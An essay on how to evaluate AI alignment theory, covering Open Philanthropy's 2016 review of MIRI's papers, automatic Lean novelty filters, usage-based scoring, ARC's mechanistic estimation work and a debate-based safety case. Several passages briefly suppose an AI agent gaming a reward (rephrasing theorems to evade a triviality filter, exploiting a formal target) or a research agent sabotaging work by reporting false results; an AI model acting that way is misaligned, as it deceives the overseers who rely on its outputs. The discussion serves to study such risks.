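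Open Philanthropy consulted four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight external reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). Each of the four written papers received reviews from two advisers and one or two external reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and the program officer Daniel Dewey assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. The advisers and three senior staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

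Open Philanthropy asked about relevance and progress separately. The external reviewers judged whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Their instructions were to leave AI risk aside. The advisers judged how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of their opinion of it, and then to what extent further work of this kind would reduce AI risk.

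The paper on self-reasoning programs shows why the separation mattered. A program that rewrites itself might need a proof that its next version is safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a sufficiently strong, consistent logic from proving its own consistency. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool for a proof assistant that avoids this problem for any chosen number of levels, though each extra level requires stronger assumptions. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. A single overall score would have hidden the split in one adviser's judgment. The adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual for safety, because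 they expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb instead of proving theorems about themselves.

### The verdict

The reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the main exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This measure of progress is rough, but splitting a paper in two would not raise it.

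The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, though some thought the agenda could have significant value if executed well. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Besides the five results, the smaller grant reflected MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, the time its staff had spent on the review, and the chance that the reviewers were wrong.

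### A paper about answers that arrive late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. A program makes a series of predictions but may learn each answer only much later. It can consult a set of forecasters, and ideally its average error would approach that of the best one.

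The paper first shows that this is impossible in general. In a simplified version of its example, every answer is 0 or 1, and the answers come in blocks, each ten times as long as the one before. A coin flip decides whether a block is all 0s or all 1s, and the program receives the answers only when the block ends. One forecaster always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and a third always predicts ½. Each prediction's error is the square of its distance from the answer.

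At the end of a block of 1s, at least 90% of all answers are 1s, so the forecaster that always predicts 1 has an average error of at most 0.1. The program had to predict each block before receiving the result of the coin flip, so its expected error is at least 0.25, the error from always predicting ½, and the gap never closes. A program that copies whichever forecaster has the best record does even worse. After a block of 1s, it predicts 1 throughout the next block, where its error is equally likely to be 0 or 1, or 0.5 on average.

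The paper therefore assumes that one forecaster makes the best possible prediction at every step, given the answers seen so far. It then gives an algorithm, EvOp, whose predictions eventually match that forecaster's. EvOp compares forecasters on predictions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next prediction. In the example, EvOp counts about one answer per block, so the latest block no longer dominates the record and the forecaster that predicts ½ scores best.

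The two external reviewers were both unimpressed but disagreed about why.

- **Difficulty.** One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. A MIRI employee later said that the proof had taken less than a week.
- **Novelty.** One knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The other pointed to an earlier theorem that allows them, provided they grow slowly enough.
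- **Correctness.** One found gaps in a lemma that the main theorem depends on, and suspected that fixing them would take considerable effort. Taylor then published clarifications. The other complained of hand-waving but did not identify these gaps.

A proof assistant would have exposed the gaps, but it could not have settled the other disagreements or resolved the objection from the adviser who reviewed the paper. The adviser said the theorem assumes a forecaster that does well on both short and long computations, when the hard part is explaining how anything could learn to do that.

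### MIRI's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms and agreed that neither this paper nor another, *Inductive Coherence*, was particularly compelling on its own. Soares valued the relationship between them, which someone who read only one of the papers would have had little chance of seeing. *Inductive Coherence* describes a reasoner that respects logical connections, so that claims it knows to be mutually exclusive get probabilities that add up to at most 1. The paper on delays describes one that learns statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simple methods for doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

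Soares also corrected a reviewer who asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. The authors had designed their example to show that this method fails, much as it does in the simplified version above.

Before the reviews came in, Soares had predicted how the external reviewers would rate each paper.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
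|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both external reviewers unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both external reviewers critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | 65% | 25% | External reviewer enthusiastic |

Soares was broadly right about the first three but too pessimistic about the last, and had not expected anyone to find serious technical flaws. MIRI also predicted more generally that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

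If that was true, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made little progress and 60% of the time if it had made a lot. Starting from even odds, one unimpressed reviewer should lower the probability of substantial progress only to 43%, while an impressed one should raise it to 67%. But a group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction, so a funder cannot simply accept it. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction alongside its findings and said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

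Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a senior researcher at MIRI, expected reviewers to be unimpressed for a different reason. He thought that techniques usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores, which reviewers would feel they could have thought of themselves. In his view, a proof that looked hard was more likely a sign that MIRI was still confused. This is a good argument against rewarding difficulty, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell which simple ideas are important.

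Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two questions that no theorem in the papers addressed, so better proofs would not have narrowed it much. One was how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Soares thought alignment without that understanding would be harder than the advisers did, and was more hopeful that research could change which kind came first.

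### A larger grant and a low estimate

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its 2016 grant. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

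The review did not persuade the advisers, and on balance their opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But Open Philanthropy now had a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and a funder can reasonably pay for such a chance even if the research will most likely achieve little. Averaging the reviewers' scores would have given the new review much less influence.

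The same year, Dewey published a personal assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that seeks complete and principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide. Dewey gave a mature version of this work about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance after accounting for other approaches.

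Dewey knew of no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for a much stronger benefit than inspiration. Dewey was more optimistic about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

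Dewey also took the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as evidence against the agenda. Dewey admitted that MIRI's work on decision theory was a counterexample, since few professional philosophers had taken it up even though Dewey was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy. Dewey still wanted some of the research on agent design to continue, because few others would fund it and a 10% chance of a large benefit was worth something.

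### How the judgments look ten years later

MIRI moved away from agent foundations in stages. From 2017 to 2020 its main focus was a new, engineering-heavy research programme, which Soares said in December 2020 had largely failed. In 2023 it turned towards policy and public communication (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). MIRI (2024) then announced that it would part ways with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. A former member of the team was still looking for funding more than a month later (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

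The research continued elsewhere. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, a tool from the grain of truth work that Open Philanthropy left out, to study agents that learn about one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way for an agent to estimate what another will do before it can prove the answer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves guarantees for an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor in risky situations. The paper leaves versions of the agent that a computer could run for future work, so the gap that worried the reviewers in 2016 remains.

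The advisers' conditional judgment has held up best. Deep learning produced today's most capable AI systems, which do not choose their actions by proving theorems about themselves. Some of them prove theorems very well, but the adviser who doubted Fallenstein and Kumar's paper had already allowed for reasoners that use logic when useful. Open Philanthropy asked on its form how each paper might turn out to be relevant or irrelevant, so readers can check such answers a decade later.

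MIRI's change of direction supports the advisers less than it may seem to, because its leaders came to doubt that anyone's alignment research would succeed in time, including the approaches Dewey preferred. Some people at MIRI also still think highly of the earlier work. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and described many of its ideas as foundational to later discussions of agency. This is one employee's opinion, but work without practical applications can still be useful if it influences how researchers think.

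The judgment about progress has held up less well, partly because of timing. MIRI considered logical induction the strongest of the five results, but it was the only one that no external reviewer could read. If Open Philanthropy had waited some months, the reviewers would have had a finished paper. The small first grant let Open Philanthropy support MIRI while waiting for better evidence. Waiting has limits, though, because the agenda's relevance has become easier to judge but less time remains to act on the answer.

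### The cost of the same care for several hundred papers

Open Philanthropy did not report how long the reviews took. Its write-up accounts for 17 of them: eight by advisers on the written papers, seven by external reviewers, and two of logical induction. If each took 10 hours, the reviews took 170 hours. Dewey's study added 100 hours, and an eight-hour meeting of seven people added 56. The total is 326 hours, or about 65 per result. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $49,000, a tenth of the grant. The total excludes the considerable time MIRI's staff spent answering questions.

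Some of this work would not grow with the number of papers. If all the papers belonged to one agenda, someone would need to study that agenda only once. The lower figures in the table therefore include only the reviews, at 34 hours per paper, while the higher figures multiply all the work by the number of papers. A working year is 1,800 hours.

| Papers | Hours | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
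| 300 | 10,000–20,000 | 6–11 | $1.5–2.9 million |
| 722, as in OpenAI's release | 25,000–47,000 | 14–26 | $3.7–7.1 million |

A large funder could afford this but might not find enough reviewers. Three hundred papers would need about 1,020 reviews. If 12 people shared the work, each would write 85 reviews, which would take nearly half a working year. Open Philanthropy struggled to find even one suitable external reviewer for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

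*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a faster kind of survey. It took about two hours per entry, and it warns that its writers were not specialists in almost any of the topics. At that rate, 300 papers would take about 600 hours. Such a survey can help people find work worth reading, but two hours would rarely be enough to find a gap in a lemma or notice that two modest papers point to a better one.

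A funder could also review a random sample in depth. Reviewing 20 papers out of 300 would cost about $200,000 at the higher rate and give a fair idea of typical quality. But if most of the value lay in one paper, as MIRI believed it did with logical induction, the sample would have only a 7% chance of including it.

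## Ways to judge a theorem by its bearing on alignment

Reviews like those Open Philanthropy commissioned take 34 hours or more per paper, so people who expect AI to write alignment theory in bulk have reason to look for faster tests. Researchers have suggested several, but the ones a computer can run without help have the least to do with alignment.

### Filtering out trivial and known theorems

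*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes AViD Journal, a program that uses four steps to translate a mathematics paper's theorems into Lean and judge whether each one is new.

1. The program tries to prove the theorem with six of Lean's automatic commands, allowing 10 to 30 seconds for each. If one succeeds, it labels the theorem trivial.
2. Otherwise it searches Mathlib for a match.
3. If Mathlib has none, it searches two indexes of theorems written in ordinary prose, with about 17 million entries between them. An AI judge compares the closest candidates with the original.
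4. If Mathlib does contain the theorem, the program can measure how many lemmas the old and new proofs share.

For example, two proofs that √2 is irrational used 18 lemmas between them and had 5 in common. Their distance is 1 − 5/18 = 0.72, and the program treats two proofs as different if their distance is above 0.5. The measure is less reliable when translation into Lean hides a proof's idea. Euclid and Euler proved in different ways that there are infinitely many primes, but the Lean versions of both proofs just cited the theorem that Mathlib already had.

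Porto tested the triviality step on 24 theorems, and it gave the expected answer for 22. It caught four trivial ones, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and let through 18 others. The remaining two had no agreed answer in advance. For one of these, Porto had asked a language model for an original theorem, and it gave a statement about even numbers that an automatic command proved at once. But Porto chose all 24 theorems, and most are textbook results, so the score is weak evidence of how the filter would handle research.

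The search for known results did worse on real papers. Porto collected papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. The program produced faithful Lean statements for four of them and flagged none as a duplicate. Porto then searched both indexes by name for the 12 earlier works that withdrawal notices had identified, and neither index contained any of them. Most were journal articles from before 1991, including a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. People tend to rediscover old results, which the indexes cover badly.

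Better indexes would help, but they would not have revealed that the results in the cone metric papers reduce to Banach's theorem. That reduction requires constructing an ordinary metric, which a search for similar statements cannot do.

An author could also get past the triviality step by writing a theorem awkwardly. One of Lean's commands quickly proved that the sum of four even numbers is even, but it had earlier run more than ten times over its time limit on a more complicated version of the same statement. An AI agent rewarded for passing could rephrase a trivial theorem until every command timed out.

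The filter could also make the opposite mistake and classify a hard result as trivial. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. An AI model had helped find it, and a computer can check it in seconds. If the formal statement included the counterexample, an automatic command might well prove the statement, and the filter would classify the result as trivial even though the counterexample was hard to find.

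Such filters are still worth using because they take little effort to run. Porto describes another program, LeanConjecturer, that generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files and used similar checks to reduce them to 3,776. The checks save a reader from going through the other 8,500 or so, but they give no reason to think that any of the remaining 3,776 matters.

### Counting uses in later proofs

A theorem that helps people prove other theorems is probably worth more than one that nobody uses. A post on an alignment forum suggests measuring this usefulness automatically. A computer would generate random statements in the language of set theory, give an AI prover the theorem as an extra assumption, and record how often the prover used it to prove or disprove a statement. The post's author hopes that alignment problems have mathematical solutions that are simple in the way logical induction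 is, and that experts could recognize one in a few days. An AI system could then search for simple structures with many short, useful theorems, and people would add further requirements.

The post also gives an example where the measure fails. The law of associativity, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), should score fairly well, but the false statement 1 = 2 would score far higher. Because 1 = 2 contradicts ordinary arithmetic, a prover could use it to prove or disprove any statement in a couple of lines, so it would outscore every true theorem.

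Requiring a proof before scoring a theorem excludes 1 = 2, but a similar theorem can still qualify. Suppose a researcher's definition of an "ideal agent" contradicts itself. Then "if an ideal agent exists, 1 = 2" is a true theorem with a valid proof, and a prover could use it to derive anything about ideal agents. The score would make sense only after someone checked the assumptions for contradictions.

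Scoring theorems by how often they are used can mislead, even when the theorems are true and their assumptions are consistent. Porto cites a study of Mathlib by Li and colleagues that covered about 308,000 entries and 8.4 million links between them. The second most used entry was the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result in number theory, was not among the 100 most used. Counting uses mostly finds basic facts that proofs in every area rely on.

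One could instead measure how much a theorem shortens other proofs. A lemma that shortens 1,000 proofs by one line each saves 1,000 lines, while one that shortens five proofs by 400 lines each saves 2,000. This would favour deeper results, but someone would still have to choose which proofs to count. They would have to come from alignment theory, because a theorem about corrigible agents would hardly ever help prove a random statement in set theory.

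If the theorem's author supplied the list, the measure would be easy to game. For instance, the chain of restatements in Pegden's experiment could have scored well, because each lemma in it helps prove another. The list would be fairer if other researchers settled it before anyone proved the theorem.

### Replacing broad assumptions with better ones

Another suggestion, from a forum discussion of formal methods, is a table with a row for each approach to alignment and a column for each assumption that any of them needs. Readers would rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are. A new theorem would count as progress if it reached a similar conclusion but replaced a broad assumption with one that people had better reason to believe.

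The commenter's example of a broad assumption is that a model trained only to predict its data never behaves strategically. This is almost certainly too strong for real systems, but it gives researchers somewhere to start. A later theorem might assume only that such a model, when used to check another system's work, is honest in 99% of cases, a rate testers could try to estimate. The guarantee would also be weaker. If failures are independent, the chance that 100 checks are all honest is only 37%. The table should therefore record what each theorem concludes as well as what it assumes.

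Research on debate is an example of this kind of progress. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that honest arguments would win. Their analysis allowed the honest side an exponential number of computing steps. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, such as 100³, or one million. In 2025 they addressed the problem that a dishonest debater can, with little computation, produce an argument so tangled that finding the flaw is infeasible. Their solution needs a new assumption, roughly that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely the smaller claims seem.

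A theorem count would only add these papers' theorems to the total. The table would show that a condition people can at least investigate had replaced an impossible requirement. It would also have exposed the weak point in MIRI's 2016 paper on delayed answers, which was the assumption of a forecaster that already did well on long computations.

Lean helps a little to fill in the table because it makes authors write down every assumption a proof uses. It does not list the assumptions people make when they decide that a mathematical object represents a real AI system. A critic in the same discussion objected that formal methods leave their own assumptions unquestioned, and that much of the work in a young field is noticing what everyone has taken for granted.

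Authors could manipulate the table by moving an assumption into a definition, where readers are less likely to notice it. They could also split one implausible assumption into five that each sound reasonable. Five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely to be true have only a 33% chance of all being true. Researchers from different schools would also fill in the same column differently, because they would disagree about which assumptions are well grounded.

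### Testing predictions on real systems

Measurements on real systems could settle some of these disagreements, at least for theories that make predictions. People disagree about whether agent foundations makes any. A critic on one forum compared it to string theory, arguing that both fields study things nobody can experiment on, extremely high energies in string theory and idealized superintelligent systems in agent foundations. The critic had seen no testable predictions from agent foundations about current or near-future AI.

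An agent foundations researcher replied that the critic had misunderstood the field, and that most colleagues did not work by reasoning about ideal superintelligences. The researcher wanted a general theory of agency that included testable predictions about present systems, and the critic asked to see those predictions.

Another participant gave an example involving Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The participant had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this kind of prediction without special training, and apparently they do. Someone also cited a finding that early training on a similar task makes a model better at predicting text.

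This answers the claim that the field predicts nothing, but it is a weak test. Language models are good at finding many kinds of patterns, so someone who had never heard of Solomonoff induction might have expected the same result. One defender of the field called the connection very loose. In a stronger test, the theory would correctly predict a number that a rival theory got wrong.

#### Competing with sampling

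The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the reversible-circuit conjecture discussed earlier, tests its methods against random sampling. It wants to estimate a neural network's average behavior at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using no more compute.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to see one. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

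ARC's "matching sampling principle" is that for every kind of network there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, given a short explanation of the network's structure. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the structure, without relying on unexamined inputs being similar to examined ones. For example, suppose a network takes a string of n bits, and the estimator starts from a structural argument that the average output is 0. It then checks 100 inputs, and each gives an output of 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it revises its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked.

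The first version of the principle had a loophole. The explanation could contain just the network's average output, and the estimator could return it. This is the same trick as answering "which x satisfy this equation?" with "the set of x that satisfy it". ARC closed the loophole by requiring the estimator to give good answers, on average, to randomly chosen questions, because a short explanation cannot list all the answers in advance.

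Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this plan in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer of units feeds the next. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including averages, correlations and similar quantities for larger groups of units. It then calculates how each layer changes this description, without running the network on any actual input.

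For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their method takes time proportional to only n/ε² when ε is small enough. With n = 256 and ε = 1/256, these are about 4.3 billion and 17 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The theorem covers a fixed number of layers and a restricted class of networks, and it gives no guarantee at any particular width. The team therefore also tested the method on a more common type of network, with four hidden layers of 256 units each. It beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation.

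The method had a larger advantage over sampling on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, with about as much compute as N samples take, it could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, the event has a probability of one in 100 million, and a million samples would have only a 1% chance of including it.

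These networks had random weights and were untrained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. The present method ignores complicated patterns that training can make important. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends ARC's approach to several other problems, none of which involves anything learned. ARC had earlier made partial progress on a network with one trained layer. Its *AlgZoo* provides models with fewer than 1,500 parameters to practise on, where researchers can compare an estimate's error with the computation it took.

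#### A formal substitute that failed

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so nobody can fully state the matching sampling principle in Lean. ARC hoped to find a formal substitute. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls roughly like 1/N, so its sum over all N grows without limit. The conjectured estimator's error would fall just fast enough to keep that sum finite. If such an estimator always existed, AI systems could search for it using this purely formal property, without a definition of "mechanistic".

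ARC found such estimators for several problems. Just before ARC planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and ARC checked it in Lean. The counterexample refutes only a version that limits how much of the data an estimator can look at. The version about computing time is very likely false too, but disproving it may require an unproved assumption. ARC studied the counterexample enough to be confident that it was a real obstacle, not a loophole in the wording.

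The substitute also failed to exclude quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random. These methods often beat ordinary sampling in just this way, but they are not mechanistic. An AI system rewarded for the formal property could have earned the full reward by rediscovering them. ARC still sometimes gives AI systems this target as a rough guide, but it no longer treats the research as a priority.

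The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call that a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI would soon be able to tackle such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. The disproof adds little to a theorem count, but it changed what a research group works on, and few of the theorems discussed so far have done that.

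The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also indicated what failure would look like. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, says that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He adds in *Returning to ARC* that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

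Experiments are harder to game than the previous tests, but a team can still pick networks that suit its method or compare it with a weak rival. It can also choose the unit that favors its method. ARC's method does fewer calculations than sampling but often takes longer to run, because the team has not optimized it for real hardware. ARC reports this, but a team that wanted to impress a funder could leave it out. An experiment may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the theorem. Wu and colleagues proved their result for one class of networks and ran most of their experiments on another, so the experiments support the method more directly than they support the proof.

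### Finding the theorem's place in a safety case

A method that works on real networks still has to affect what a developer does. This is easier to check with a safety case, which sets out the premises behind a decision. A reviewer can ask which premise a theorem supports and what the developer would do differently if the theorem were false.

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The argument that the agent is safe enough to use has four premises:

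- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
- The company can tolerate some errors in this setting.

The theorems on debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues bear on the second premise. If the theorems were false, the developer would lose much of its reason to think that a winning debater is honest, and would have to find other evidence or keep the agent out of sensitive research. The theorems provide almost no support for the other three premises, which depend on how training went, how the developer monitors the agent, and how much damage one false result could do.

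This also shows why proving more theorems about one premise soon stops helping. Suppose the four premises are independent and each is 90% likely to be true. The probability that all four hold is then about 66%. A theorem that raises the second premise's probability to 99% increases this to 72%. Further theorems that raise it to 99.9% add less than one percentage point, however many there are. An experiment that raised one of the other premises from 90% to 95% would add about four points.

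ARC's plan would use its theorems in a similar way. ARC wants to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. A theorem that bounded the estimator's error would support the claim that a low estimate is accurate. If the theorem were false, the developer should not rely on that estimate. But the plan also needs a way to handle real-world inputs and a precise account of good behaviour, and ARC has spent little time on either.

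#### Checking the question

Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people should leave proofs to the computer and spend their effort on the statement, the definitions, the assumptions, and whether the question was worth asking. Miranda expects this to take far less work than checking a proof.

That is good advice for a safety case, where a reviewer could compare the theorem's conclusion with the premise it is meant to support, then check whether its assumptions hold for the system. It saves less work when the definitions are long, as with the classification of finite simple groups. Miranda is also unusually optimistic about how much people can express in mathematics, and includes love among the things they can. Alignment researchers have struggled to define "corrigible", so they may spend most of their time deciding on the question.

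An author could game this test by attaching a theorem to a premise that the argument does not need. A reviewer can catch this by deleting the theorem and seeing whether the case gets weaker. A harder problem is a developer that has already decided to release its model and adds theorems to make the decision look rigorous. The developer could be required to state in advance which results would stop the release, but someone outside the company would have to hold it to that.

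The debate case shows that a theorem can serve a specific purpose in an argument about safety, but it is a sketch with open research problems, so it doesn't establish that the test works in practice.

### Theory that becomes useful late

Early theory may fail all of these tests, because they measure value that a theorem already has or could soon have. ARC's method for random networks developed from an algorithm that the center published in an appendix in 2022. At that time, the algorithm could not have passed the test of beating sampling. The center found the missing details only after it made beating sampling its goal, and the results appeared in 2026. A funder that demanded measurable benefits in 2022 might have ended the work.

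Suppose each early theory costs one unit to fund, and one in 20 eventually returns 50 units. Funding all 20 would then produce a net gain of 30 units, which would be lost if a strict test rejected them all. This is a strong argument for funding some theory with no clear use.

However, anyone can describe a weak theorem as early theory, including most of those on cone metric spaces. If easy proofs lead to another 180 projects with no prospects, funding all 200 costs 200 units and still returns only 50. People also remember the theories that became useful and forget most of the others, so the true success rate may be lower than it seems. And a theory that becomes useful in 30 years will not help if developers build very powerful AI in five.

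A reasonable compromise is to ask researchers doing early work what a first sign of success would be and when to expect it. ARC's 2022 algorithm could have met this requirement, as could Christiano's current bet. A funder could also reserve part of its budget for work that a well-informed expert judges worthwhile but that fails every other test. Logical induction got some of its support this way.

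The table shows how three earlier cases do on the tests. The cone metric theorems do best on the automatic tests even though most of them are redundant. Logical induction does poorly on the tests closest to safety, but those tests cannot show whether it is a dead end or just at an early stage.

| Test | Cone metric theorems | Steering threshold | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | Most would probably pass, because the filter would have to construct an ordinary metric to see the redundancy | Should fail, since it is one line of algebra, but this depends on which commands the filter tries | Passes |
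| Use in later proofs | Scores well if later papers on the same topic count | Scores poorly, since anyone can rederive it | More than 40 results in the original paper, and some use in later work on agents |
| Better assumptions | Makes no assumptions about AI | Assumes a fixed trade-off between users and revenue, which fitted real chatbots poorly | No longer assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence, but allows it unlimited time |
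| Tests on real systems | Nothing to test | Testable, with mostly unfavourable results on flight recommendations | Algorithm too slow for a useful direct test |
| Place in a safety case | None | Could support a limit on harm to users if the trade-off stayed stable | No clear premise yet |
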